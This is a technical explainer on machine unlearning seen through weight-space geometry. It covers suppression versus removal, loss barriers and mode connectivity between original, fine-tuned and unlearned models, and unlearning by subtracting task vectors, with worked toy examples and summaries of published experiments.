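# Loss basins of unlearned models: mode connectivity, task-vector subtraction and interpolation back to the original weights

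## Unlearning and the geometry of weights: the ideas needed

Machine unlearning means trying to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned a chosen part of its data. Much of the early work responded to privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but deleting a file does not change a model that has already trained on it, because the data has already affected the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it computes. Researchers have since applied the idea to copyrighted books and to knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

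The original model is the trained model before any intervention. The forget set is the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the data on which performance should be preserved. A developer could comply with any removal request by training a new model from scratch on the retain set alone. This model, the retrained reference, is the standard for true removal. For a large model it costs too much to produce, so an unlearning method instead adjusts the original weights to produce the unlearned model.

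Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, restate the usual formal criterion. It has two tolerances, ε and δ, and an unlearning method meets it if, for every region R of the space of possible weights,

Pr[retrained reference lies in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[unlearned model lies in R] + δ,

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged. Probabilities come in because training is partly random: a different random start, or a different order of examples, gives different weights. The criterion therefore compares two clouds of possible models. An unlearned model may lie a long way from one particular retrained reference and still satisfy it, since a second retraining run would have ended somewhere else too.

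The retrained reference can still do well on the forget set. If the forget set holds two pictures of circles and the retain set holds many more, a model that never saw those two will still recognize them. Unlearning should remove only the extra knowledge that came from training on the forget set. For a single example, researchers measure this with a memorization score, which is the probability that a model gets the example right when it is trained on the full dataset, minus the probability when that example is left out. A photograph of a cat labeled "chair" scores high because no other data would lead a model to that answer. An ordinary photograph of a cat with the correct label scores close to zero, so there is almost nothing to remove.

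Sometimes the forget set is only a sample of what the model should forget. Someone who wants a model to lose its knowledge of dangerous pathogens, for example, cannot list every training document that touches on them. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that the proper reference is then a model trained without any example of the topic. They would reserve "unlearning" for that aim and use "untraining" for the narrower aim of removing the influence of the listed documents, though most of the literature calls both "unlearning". The difference affects how to interpret a recovery test, since a model retrained without the listed documents might still know the topic from others.

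### Removal, suppression and the main methods

Removal leaves nothing in the weights to recover, while suppression stops a model from showing knowledge that its weights still hold. Testing the model's answers cannot distinguish the two, because both would produce wrong answers.

In *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) collect evidence that methods meant to remove knowledge often only suppress it. In one experiment they describe, an unlearned model invented an answer to a question from the forget set but gave the correct answer when researchers prompted it with only part of the question. Other experiments found relearning, in which further training brought the forgotten material back even though the new data did not contain it.

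*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), another survey, ranks the possible results of unlearning on three levels. At the lowest level, the model doesn't reveal the material under ordinary prompts, which protects only against people who can only ask it questions. At the middle level, its internal representations of the material are weaker but still present. At the highest level, it behaves like a model trained from scratch without the forget set. The survey puts most gradient-based methods at the lowest level.

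Evidence from inside the network supports the same conclusion. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang and Lee (2026) examined twelve unlearning methods for image classifiers. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a layer's activity into separately readable features, to find the features that belonged to the forgotten class. Steering those features while the network ran restored the forgotten class at high rates for most of the methods. The middle layers had kept the information, and only the final decision had changed. These rates are easiest to judge against the rate for a model retrained without the class, which may also have learned features that happen to fit it. Still, the result is a good reason not to rank methods by how completely the forgotten answers vanish. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes from model studies that stronger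 suppression alone need not imply better removal.

Four methods come up again and again in this literature:

- Gradient ascent trains the model on the forget set with the usual training loss reversed, so that the probability of the forgotten text falls.
- Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set to gradient ascent, to limit the damage to everything else.
- Negative preference optimization (NPO) also lowers the probability of the forgotten text, but it measures that probability relative to the original model's, in a loss that makes the model break down far more slowly than under gradient ascent.
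- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains the model so that its internal activations on forget-set text move towards a fixed random vector, while its activations on retain-set text stay near those of the original model.

Ren and colleagues class gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO as attempts at removal, and RMU as suppression by design.

Most of the test material comes from three benchmarks. TOFU uses questions and answers about invented authors, so the facts in the forget set can't appear in a model's other training data. MUSE scores an unlearned model on six criteria, including whether it still reproduces the unlearned text verbatim, whether it can still answer questions about the content, and whether an outsider can detect that the text was in its training data. WMDP tests for hazardous knowledge, for example about biological weapons.

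### Distance, lines and barriers

The weights are another kind of evidence. A model's N weights, listed in a fixed order, are the coordinates of a point in an N-dimensional space called weight space. Training moves this point, and unlearning moves it again. The weight distance between two models is the Euclidean distance between their points, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights.

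Some unlearning methods don't change the weights. Ren and colleagues describe methods that instead put instructions or misleading examples into the prompt. The distance from the original weights is then zero, and the model retains everything the original model learned.

For methods that do change the weights, the distance moved is hard to interpret without knowing the direction. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) took image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They moved the weights of one trained network in a straight line towards a random point as far away as a second trained network. In networks sixteen times the usual width, accuracy barely changed along the whole line. When they made the distance five times longer, accuracy held for a short stretch and then dropped sharply. A large change in the weights can therefore leave behaviour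 almost unchanged if it is in a harmless direction.

Linear interpolation examines the space between two models. With weights θ₀ and θ₁, it produces the models

θ(t) = (1 − t)·θ₀ + t·θ₁, for t from 0 to 1.

Each value of t gives a complete model that a researcher can run and score, and one method of unlearning, the subtraction of a task vector, moves a model along a line of this kind on purpose. The standard measure of what happens on the way comes from Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They took the worst point on the line and subtracted the average of the two ends:

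barrier = max over t of L(θ(t)) − ½·[L(θ₀) + L(θ₁)].

Frankle and colleagues defined this for the error rate, and Kiss and colleagues give the version for the loss L, the quantity that training minimizes. Frankle and colleagues tested thirty evenly spaced values of t and, to allow for noise, counted a barrier below two percentage points of error as no barrier.

Kiss and colleagues state the formula for two models of roughly equal loss, and this condition matters for unlearning. If the forget-set loss climbs steadily from 0.1 at the original model to 4.1 at the unlearned one, the maximum is 4.1 and the average of the ends is 2.1. The formula then gives a barrier of 2.0, even though the loss never rises above its value at the unlearned model. Any method that raises the forget-set loss will produce a positive barrier in this way. The formula makes sense on the retain set, where both models should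 do well. On the forget set, it is fairer to compare the loss at each point with the straight-line mixture of the two end losses, (1 − t)·L(θ₀) + t·L(θ₁), and look for a rise above that.

A mode is a trained model with low loss. Two modes have mode connectivity if the loss stays low along some path between them, which may be curved. They have linear mode connectivity if the loss stays low along the straight line between them. A loss basin is a region of weight space where the loss stays low, including on the straight line between any two of its points, so a barrier on the line between two models means that no single basin contains both. Experiments must determine whether a model stays in its original basin after further training.

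### A model with two weights

A toy model shows that distance between weights, loss barriers and differences in behaviour need not go together. The model multiplies a number x by w₁ and then by w₂, and should return x unchanged. Its loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)², which is zero when w₁w₂ = 1. The zero-loss weights form a hyperbola in the plane with two separate branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative.

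| Two perfect models | Weight distance | Loss at the midpoint | Does a zero-loss curve join them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1.25, 0.8) | 0.32 | 0.0002 | yes |
| (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | 2.83 | 1 | no |
| (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) | 9.04 | 4.1 | yes |
| (10, 0.1) and (20, 0.05) | 10.0 | 0.016 | yes |

Every model in the table computes the same function. Both ends of each line have zero loss and the loss peaks at the midpoint, so the midpoint loss is also the barrier. For the closest pair, the midpoint is (1.125, 0.9), with a product of 1.0125 and a loss of 0.0125², about 0.0002, so in practice the two models share a basin. Between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the midpoint is (0, 0), a model that outputs zero for every input. Any path from a positive w₁ to a negative one crosses w₁ = 0, where the loss is 1, so a curved path can't avoid the barrier either.

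The two points in the last row are more than three times as far apart as (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but the barrier between them is about sixty times lower. A larger distance between weights therefore does not imply a higher barrier or a larger change in behaviour, which is zero in all four rows.

The same symmetries exist in real networks. In many common designs, multiplying the weights that lead into a neuron by a positive constant and dividing the weights that lead out of it by the same constant leaves the output unchanged. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, proved that for a broad class of networks with this property, the loss barrier on the straight line between two zero-loss models can be arbitrarily high, even when both models lie in the same connected piece of the zero-loss set. The pair (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) is a small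 example, and replacing 10 and 0.1 with a larger number and its reciprocal raises the barrier without limit.

The split into two branches arises partly because the middle layer has only one neuron. Zhao and colleagues showed that the perfect solutions of a two-layer linear network with square, invertible weight matrices form exactly two separate pieces, whatever the network's width. But once the middle layer has two or more neurons, reordering them can move a model from one piece to the other without changing what the network computes.

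Zhao and colleagues also worked out when the loss stays low along a straight line between two models. Suppose the models lie a distance d apart on a curve of constant loss whose curvature is at most κ. When κ·d is small, the line between them strays from the set of models with that loss by at most about κ·d²/8. If the loss also changes only gradually, it stays low on the whole line. For (1, 1) and (1.25, 0.8), the maximum curvature is about 0.71, which gives a limit of 0.0091, and the midpoint lies about 0.0087 from the hyperbola. Very close models rarely show a barrier because the limit shrinks with the square of d.

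### Why a curve is weaker evidence than a line

Two groups found at about the same time that low-loss curves join separately trained networks, even though the loss is high on the straight lines between them. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starts. On the straight line between two VGG-16 networks, the error on CIFAR-10 reached 90%, no better than guessing among ten classes. They then replaced the line with a path that had one bend, and trained the position of the bend by repeatedly measuring the loss at a random point on the path and adjusting the bend to lower it. The loss along the finished path was nearly constant.

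Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, used a technique from molecular physics to find low-loss paths between trained networks. They placed a chain of intermediate models between two networks, reduced each model's loss by moving its weights at right angles to the chain, and added more models wherever the loss along the chain was still too high. The training loss along the resulting paths stayed essentially at the level of the endpoints, while the error on test images rose slightly. They concluded that good solutions are better seen as points on one connected low-loss surface than as the bottoms of separate valleys.

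If that is right, finding a low-loss curve between two models reveals little about that particular pair. Frankle and colleagues expected curved paths to join all the networks they studied, including those with high barriers on the straight line, so the existence of a curve would not show which pairs share a basin. The search for a curve can also end in very different places. Garipov and colleagues ran theirs twice between the same two VGG-16 networks, which lay 50 apart, and the two bends ended up 29.6 apart. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) extended the finding to an image generator and to a model that matches pictures with captions. They retrained the network after every small move to bring its loss back down. A straight line cannot be adjusted this way because its two endpoints fix it completely.

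Models along a low-loss curve also don't all behave alike. Garipov and colleagues combined the predictions of one endpoint with those of a model 40% of the way along the curve. This pair performed as well as a pair of independently trained networks, which requires the two models to make different mistakes. A low-loss curve from an original model to an unlearned one could similarly pass through models with different knowledge.

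Yao and colleagues name two situations in which loss stays low along the straight line between two networks' weights. In the first, the networks were trained separately, but someone has reordered their neurons to match. In the second, the networks shared the early part of their training. Frankle and colleagues tested the effect of shared training by training two copies of a network from the same starting weights, varying only the order and random alteration of the images. For all but the smallest network, error in the middle of the line rose to the level of guessing. This rise disappeared when the copies shared the first part of training. Sharing the first 3% was enough for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and the first 20% for a ResNet-50 on the much larger ImageNet.

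Two retrained references can therefore have a loss barrier between them even when they started from identical weights and saw identical data, so a barrier between an unlearned model and a retrained reference is not a sign that removal failed. An unlearned model shares the original model's entire training history, so we would expect the loss to stay low along the line between those two. However, the copies in these experiments continued training on the same objective, whereas an unlearning method may train on a reversed one.

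## Checking whether fine-tuning has left the pretrained basin

Unlearning is a form of fine-tuning, the further training of a model already pretrained on a large general dataset. The usual view is that a fine-tuned model stays in the pretrained model's basin. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of ways to combine several models into one, gives the common explanation that fine-tuning changes the weights only a little, while models trained from random weights end up in separate regions. But much of the evidence compares two fine-tuned models, which doesn't show whether either is still in the pretrained model's basin.

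### How to run the check

The check needs two models with the same architecture, and test data for every capability of interest.

1. Compute the weight distance between the two models, for the whole network and for each layer.
2. Score the interpolated models at evenly spaced values of t. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) uses steps of 0.1 for image classifiers, about a third as fine as the thirty points that Frankle and colleagues used. Coarse steps are cheaper but can miss a narrow peak.
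3. Compute a barrier for each capability separately, because an average over many tests can hide the collapse of one. For losses, take the largest rise above the straight-line mixture of the two end losses, the definition in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025). For accuracy, Kiss and colleagues compare the lowest value on the line with the average of the two ends.
4. Repeat the measurements on a control pair, two models of the same architecture that share no training. The control shows how large a barrier the test finds when two models really do lie in separate basins. Publicly available models can serve, as they do in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*.

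The comparison in step 3 can still miss a bump when the losses at the two ends differ greatly, as they should on a forget set. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) proposed a stricter measure, the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier on any stretch of the line. Suppose the forget-set loss is 2.0 at the unlearned model, 0.4 halfway along the line, 0.6 three-quarters of the way along and 0 at the original model. At the three-quarter point, the weighted average of the two end losses is 0.5, so the barrier is only 0.1. Over just the second half of the line, the weighted average at that point is 0.2, so the barrier is 0.4, which is the convexity gap.

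### Two runs from a shared checkpoint

Frankle and colleagues found that two copies of a network stay connected if they share the early part of training. They copied a network after k steps, for many values of k, and finished training the two copies separately. The barrier shrank as k grew. Copies of a VGG-16 needed to share only the first 1.5% of training, while copies of the larger Inception-v3 needed to share 16%. Copies that branch later also have less time to drift apart, which could explain the smaller barriers. Frankle and colleagues tested this on the two CIFAR-10 networks by giving the copies a full-length training run after branching, with the learning rate (the size of each training step) back on its original schedule. The barriers hardly changed, so they depended on the state of the network at the branching point rather than on how much training remained.

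The result also depended on which data was used to measure the barrier. For the ImageNet networks, barriers were slightly higher on the training images than on the test images, and for Inception-v3 the barrier on the training images never quite disappeared at the branching points that Frankle and colleagues tried. A check on an unlearned model could similarly give different results on text from its training data and on new text.

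Frankle and colleagues kept the data and task the same after branching. Fine-tuning changes the data and often the task, so we need separate evidence on whether it leaves the pretrained basin.

### Image classifiers fine-tuned from one start

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) produced the classic evidence on fine-tuning in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet on four sets of 50,000 images. One set came from CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. The other three came from DomainNet, which contains images of the same 345 kinds of object in different styles, here photographs ("real"), clip art and quick drawings. For comparison, they also trained the same architecture on the same images from random weights.

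| Dataset | Two fine-tuned models | Two models trained from random weights | Fine-tuned and pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet real | 193 | 815 | 165 |
| DomainNet clipart | 178 | 822 | 157 |
| DomainNet quickdraw | 219 | 777 | 195 |
| CheXpert | 200 | 255 | 237 |

On DomainNet real, the two fine-tuned models were less than a quarter as far apart as the two models that started from random weights. They had also moved partly in the same direction. If each had moved 165 from the pretrained weights at right angles to the other, they would have ended up farther apart, at a distance of 233.

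On CheXpert the gap is small, with two fine-tuned models 200 apart and two networks trained from random starts 255 apart. A likely reason is that the networks with random starts moved much less there. By another measurement in the paper, they ended about a sixth as far from their starting weights as on the DomainNet sets. The line between two of them still crossed a barrier, but the line between two models fine-tuned on quickdraw, 219 apart, did not, so distance would have been a poor substitute for the barrier test.

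Neyshabur and colleagues also defined "basin" more precisely. An (ε, δ)-basin is a convex region, meaning it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Inside it, the loss differs from its average by at most ε in expectation. A step of about δ beyond the edge must raise the expected loss to at least 2ε above the inside average. Without this last condition, any small patch of a larger flat area would count as a basin.

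To find the edges, they continued the line past both fine-tuned models. On DomainNet real, with the error rate as the loss, they found an average error of 21.1% inside the basin, an ε of 0.0038 and a δ of about 49. The fine-tuned models lay close to the edge, so a flat line between two models doesn't mean that either can move much further outward along that line and stay in the basin.

Neyshabur and colleagues found no barrier on the line between two models fine-tuned on the same dataset. They also found none between models fine-tuned on different DomainNet styles, where accuracy was higher in the middle of the line than at either end. Two models trained from random weights had a barrier between them, which was only slightly lower when both started from the same random weights. On CheXpert, they also compared the best and final checkpoints from a single training run, and found a small barrier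 when the run started from random weights and none when it started from the pretrained network.

Neyshabur and colleagues did not report the same test for the whole line from the pretrained network to a fine-tuned one. The new tasks needed a new output layer with random initial values, so the pretrained network had no meaningful score on them. The researchers did move single layers back towards their pretrained values while keeping the rest of the network fine-tuned. Their conclusion that the pretrained and fine-tuned models share a basin still extends beyond the pairs they tested.

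The toy model with two weights shows why this is a separate claim. Let (1, 1) be the pretrained model, and let (3, 1/3) and (1/3, 3) be two fine-tuned models. All three have zero loss. On the line from the pretrained model to either fine-tuned one, the loss never exceeds 0.11. Halfway between the two fine-tuned models it is 3.2, about 28 times as high. So both fine-tuned models are almost connected to the pretrained model, but not to each other. Conversely, two fine-tuned models can end up together in a basin that doesn't contain the pretrained model.

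### Text classifiers in separate basins

Two years later, Juneja and colleagues found fine-tuned models that had started from the same pretrained weights but had high loss barriers between them. They studied classifiers fine-tuned from BERT, an early pretrained language model, on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (the MNLI dataset), whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP), and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). Within each task, the classifiers differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the training data and the initial values of the new output layer.

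The classifiers did about equally well on ordinary MNLI test questions but differed on sentence pairs designed to catch shortcuts. For example, "The dog scared the cat" doesn't imply "the cat scared the dog", but a classifier that only compares the words will accept the inference. Juneja and colleagues took the five classifiers that were best at avoiding this mistake and the five that were worst, and interpolated between them. The loss on ordinary MNLI questions stayed low between two good classifiers and between two poor ones, but rose between a good one and a poor one.

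Grouping all the MNLI classifiers by convexity gap produced two clusters, a larger one of classifiers sensitive to sentence structure and a smaller one of classifiers that treated a sentence as an unordered collection of words. QQP also produced two clusters, and cluster membership again predicted how a classifier handled altered word order. On CoLA, classifiers outside the main cluster were extremely rare. The clusters did not perform equally well on ordinary questions, so part of the separation may reflect differences in quality.

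Juneja and colleagues tested two alternative explanations for the barriers. The first was that the classifiers were alike except for the order of their neurons. A neuron-matching procedure found nothing to reorder, although it could have missed a better match. The second was that the poor classifiers needed more training. With further training, some QQP classifiers near the boundary moved towards the larger cluster, but those near the middle of either cluster became more firmly settled in it.

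These pairs also consist of two fine-tuned models, so each classifier might still have had a low-loss line back to BERT, as in the toy model. But a basin includes the line between any two of its points, so if a barrier separates two classifiers, at least one of them lies outside any basin that contains the pretrained weights. Starting from the same pretrained weights was therefore not enough to keep every run in one basin.

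### Direct tests on language models

The line from a pretrained model to its fine-tuned version is easier to test in a language model that generates text, because both versions predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) and can be scored with the same loss. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) reports this test for four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each line joined the base model, which had only been pretrained, to a version trained further to follow instructions. The loss fell steadily from the instruction-following version to the base model and ended 0.04 to 0.09 nats lower (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms), so none of the four lines had a barrier.

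Two other descendants of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the Coder and Math versions, failed the test. They came from continued pretraining on code and mathematics, a much heavier intervention than instruction training. Loss rose by 6.7 to 7.8 nats along the line between each version's weights and the base model's, which means the interpolated models typically gave the correct next token 800 to 2,400 times less probability. Two working language models would rarely differ so much on ordinary text, so the interpolated models had probably broken down.

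The test used general text prediction, so it can't show whether a model halfway along the line still writes working code or refuses harmful requests. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) scored such capabilities separately, with tests of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. However, it explored only the weights around instruction-trained models rather than those around the pretrained base.

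The first experiment moved the weights in random directions by adding an independent random number to each one, with the noise scale defined as the standard deviation of these numbers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the knowledge and mathematics scores did not change up to a noise scale of 0.0015. Coding fell from 0.88 without noise to 0.80 at a scale of 0.003, 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. Each capability thus had a basin with a flat floor and steep walls, but the floors differed in width. They were also wider in larger models. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion weights, hardly had a floor, while the one with 32 billion had a floor nearly twice as wide as Qwen2.5-7B's.

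A handful of random directions could be unrepresentative in a space with seven billion dimensions, so Chen and colleagues tested a large random sample. They report with 99% confidence that over 90% of directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score unchanged at a noise scale of 0.01. There is reason to doubt that scale, because their description of the test covers scales only up to 0.003, and the same model's coding score was already zero at 0.006. Elsewhere in the paper they take 0.003 as the size of the safety basin, which is the more cautious figure.

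Even with a bound of 90%, some directions can be very damaging. Chen and colleagues used an optimizer to search for the worst direction, keeping the move the same length as the random noise. All four capabilities collapsed at the smallest step they plotted.

Fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes. The direction towards an official long-context version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved much like a random one. The basin floor was narrower in the direction produced by fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. Safety collapsed quickly in the direction produced by ten steps of training on harmful requests, while knowledge, mathematics and coding survived.

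The last result is the closest analogue to unlearning, where a developer also tries to destroy one capability and keep the rest. A single conclusion that the model "stayed in the basin" would have been wrong for safety and right for the other three. Chen and colleagues found a similar split when they moved the weights in the direction of training on insecure code. The safety floor was much narrower in that direction than in the secure-code direction, while general knowledge held up equally well in both.

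### How far is too far?

Chen and colleagues also measured how far common kinds of fine-tuning move the weights. Multiplying a noise scale by the square root of the number of weights gives a length that can be compared with these distances. For seven billion weights and a scale of 0.003, the length is about 251.

| Change from the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-7B | Weight distance |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmful requests | 0.07 |
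| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, learning rate 0.000003 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, learning rate 0.00001 | 3.1 |
| Base model | 26 |
| Long-context version | 152 |
| Random noise at scale 0.003 | 251 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,821 |

The base model and the Math version differ in distance by a factor of 70. The barrier tests agree, since the instruction-trained model is connected to its base, and at the smaller 1.5B size the Math version is not. For heavy retraining, a very large distance is a useful warning sign. Chen and colleagues conclude that common fine-tuning stays within the 251 radius, but in their own results, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B lies 359 away from it.

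A small distance is less reassuring, because the radius of 251 applies to random directions and fine-tuning doesn't move the weights in a random direction. Training on harmful requests moved them by only 0.07, but safety failed fastest in that direction.

Chen and colleagues did derive a guarantee that covers every direction. It applies to a model's average score under random noise of scale σ. If that average is p before fine-tuning, then after the weights have moved a distance d it is at least

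Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guaranteed score has already dropped to 0.5 at a distance of 0.0038. The lightest fine-tuning in the table moved about eighteen times as far. The guarantee is correct but too weak to certify any real fine-tuning run, so it can't replace a measurement along the line.

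### Pass/fail scores and likelihood

The flat floors appear only when each answer is scored as right or wrong. When Chen and colleagues scored Qwen2.5-7B by likelihood, the probability the model gives to reference text, the curve was smooth and had no floor. They attribute an earlier finding, that safety declines gradually as the weights move, to likelihood scoring.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, and a change in its weights lowers this to 0.6. If the model always outputs its most probable answer, it still answers correctly, but the loss on that answer has risen from 0.11 to 0.51. Chen and colleagues argue that such thresholds are only part of the explanation, because the wording of a model's answers often changed within the basin while the final answer stayed correct.

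An unlearned model can fail every question about the forget set even when the probability of the correct answers is only slightly lower than that of the answers it gives. A check should therefore include both pass/fail scores and likelihoods. Pass/fail scores show what a user would notice, and likelihoods show changes that have not yet affected the answers.

### When fine-tuning stays connected

The evidence that the straight line from a pretrained language model to its fine-tuned version stays in the pretrained basin is strongest when the fine-tuning is light. Instruction training counted as light in all four models tested, but continued pretraining on a specialized subject did not. The learning rate matters because it affects how far the weights move. In the Alpaca runs, roughly tripling it multiplied the distance by more than twelve. These direct tests cover only a few models of up to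 eight billion weights and one kind of loss.

A low-loss line between two fine-tuned models also requires both to reach compatible solutions. Neyshabur and colleagues found such lines with every image dataset they tried. BERT's fine-tuning tasks, however, allowed two quite different solutions, and chance differences between runs were enough to lead them to different ones. Two models unlearned on the same forget set with different seeds may therefore not share a basin, even if both remain connected to the original model.

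Unlearning runs are typically short, which makes it more likely that the unlearned model is still connected to the original weights. But their loss deliberately reduces one capability, so they resemble the training on harmful requests more than instruction training. Along the straight line from the original to the unlearned model, the loss will probably stay flat on the retain set and change steeply on the forget set, though only measurements along that line can confirm this. If a method ran long enough, or with a high enough learning rate, to damage general performance, the loss may not stay flat even on the retain set.

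## Unlearning by subtracting a task vector

Subtracting a task vector relies on directions in weight space that affect one capability far more than others, such as the harmful-request direction in Chen and colleagues' experiments. A short fine-tuning run finds a direction that strengthens one capability, and moving the weights the opposite way should weaken it. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "task vector" and proposed subtracting, or negating, it to make a model forget. Ren and colleagues count negation among the attempts at removal.

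### The recipe

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the forget data with the ordinary training loss, so that the copy becomes better at the very thing that should go.
2. Subtract the weights before fine-tuning from the weights after it. The difference is the task vector τ.
3. Subtract the task vector from the original model, scaled by a coefficient λ: θ(unlearned) = θ(original) − λ·τ.
4. Repeat step 3 for a range of λ. Score each resulting model on held-out forget data and on control data, which tests abilities that should survive, and choose the λ that forgets most at an acceptable cost.

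Trying another λ requires no further training, just arithmetic and another evaluation. For image models, Ilharco and colleagues tried 21 values between 0 and 1 and chose the largest that kept at least 95% of the control accuracy. For language models, they chose the largest λ that raised perplexity on ordinary text by no more than 0.5. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. Both rules use only the control score, on the assumption that subtracting more means forgetting more, which can be checked on held-out forget data.

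Here is the recipe on invented numbers. A model has three weights, (1.0, −0.5, 2.0), and fine-tuning a copy on the forget data changes them to (1.4, −0.5, 1.8). The task vector is (0.4, 0, −0.2). With λ = 0.5, the unlearned model is

(1.0, −0.5, 2.0) − 0.5·(0.4, 0, −0.2) = (0.8, −0.5, 2.1).

Suppose that control accuracy is 80% at λ = 0, 79% at 0.25, 77% at 0.5 and 73% at 0.75, while accuracy on the forget data is 60%, 45%, 28% and 15% at the same values. Under the 95% rule, control accuracy can fall no lower than 76%, so the developer stops at λ = 0.5, where the model still gets 28% of the forget data right.

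The subtraction works entry by entry, so both models need the same architecture. Ilharco and colleagues also used only models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, and they avoided fine-tuning that adds a new output layer, because the original model has no weights to match that layer.

### Two cases with the same arithmetic

In the example, the original model already had the unwanted ability before step 1, presumably from pretraining. Often, though, a model acquires what must be removed during fine-tuning. For example, a company might fine-tune a model on its customers' messages, deploy it, and then learn that it must delete some of them. The original model is then the fine-tuned one, and the task vector points from the weights before fine-tuning to the weights after it.

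The two cases use different parts of the same line. Let t be 0 at the weights before fine-tuning and 1 at the weights after it.

| t | Weights (invented) | Material entered through the fine-tuning run | Material entered in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.4, −0.5, 1.8) | original model | fine-tuned copy |
| 0.5 | (1.2, −0.5, 1.9) | unlearned model, λ = 0.5 | not used |
| 0 | (1.0, −0.5, 2.0) | unlearned model, λ = 1 | original model |
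| −0.5 | (0.8, −0.5, 2.1) | not used | unlearned model, λ = 0.5 |
| −1 | (0.6, −0.5, 2.2) | not used | unlearned model, λ = 1 |

If the unwanted material came from the fine-tuning run, subtracting the task vector interpolates back towards the original model, which was not trained on it. At λ = 1 the result is the original model, so the material is certain to be gone, but so is everything else the model learned in the run. A smaller λ helps only if it removes the unwanted material and keeps the useful part.

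If the material came from pretraining, subtraction is extrapolation. The unlearned model lies on the line from the fine-tuned copy through the original, beyond the original, at a point that no training run has visited. There is no reason to expect a model retrained without the material to lie on this line. Low loss isn't guaranteed at the extrapolated point either, because loss basins have edges, as Neyshabur and colleagues measured.

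Subtracting a task vector is closely related to gradient ascent. A single step of ordinary gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, so subtracting that step from the starting weights gives exactly one step of gradient ascent. Over many steps the two methods differ, because subtraction reverses gradients computed while the forget-set loss was falling, which usually shrink as the fine-tuned copy learns the data. Gradient ascent computes new gradients as the loss rises, and these can grow without limit.

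### Going back along a fine-tuning run

In *Cheap Forgetting*, Pandey tested interpolation from fine-tuned weights back to the original ones on Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. Pandey fine-tuned the model on a corpus containing 100 planted 16-digit numbers, using LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and learns a small set of additions to them. Those additions are the task vector, so multiplying them by a number between 0 and 1 gives a model between the base model and the fine-tuned one.

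Pandey could extract 97% of the planted numbers from the fully fine-tuned model and 0% after moving its weights halfway back to the base model. The same move lowered the loss on held-out text from 2.39 to 2.20, which matched the base model.

At a held-out loss of about 2.25, interpolating back toward the base model left only 7% of the numbers extractable, while stopping the fine-tuning earlier, a simpler remedy, left 71%. The straight line back to the base model therefore does not retrace the training path. During training, the model memorized most of the numbers before its held-out loss had risen very far.

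The result comes from one small model, in an unusually favorable case. Fine-tuning had made the held-out loss worse, so moving halfway back to the original weights gave up no gain on that measure. If fine-tuning had taught the model something useful, there would be a trade-off between reducing extraction and keeping what the model learned. Pandey also claims no formal privacy guarantee, and half of the fine-tuning change is still in the weights when extraction reaches zero.

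A developer can guarantee exact unlearning if they plan for deletion before training. *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (Kuo, Setlur and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for data that belongs to many owners, such as the users of a service. The developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the pretrained model on each owner's data, then adds all the task vectors to the pretrained weights. When an owner asks for deletion, the developer repeats that owner's fine-tuning run to get the same task vector and subtracts it. The resulting weights are exactly those the procedure would have produced without that owner's data.

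This works because no owner's training depends on any other owner's data. If a developer instead fine-tunes one model on Anna's data and then on Ben's, Ben's run starts from weights that Anna's data has already changed. His task vector then carries some of her influence, and subtracting her task vector doesn't remove it.

The guarantee holds only if the repeated run gives identical weights, so the developer needs the same random seed, software and hardware as before, and must still have the data to be deleted. Kuo and colleagues point out that their method cannot remove anything learned in pretraining, because the pretrained model was not trained in separable pieces.

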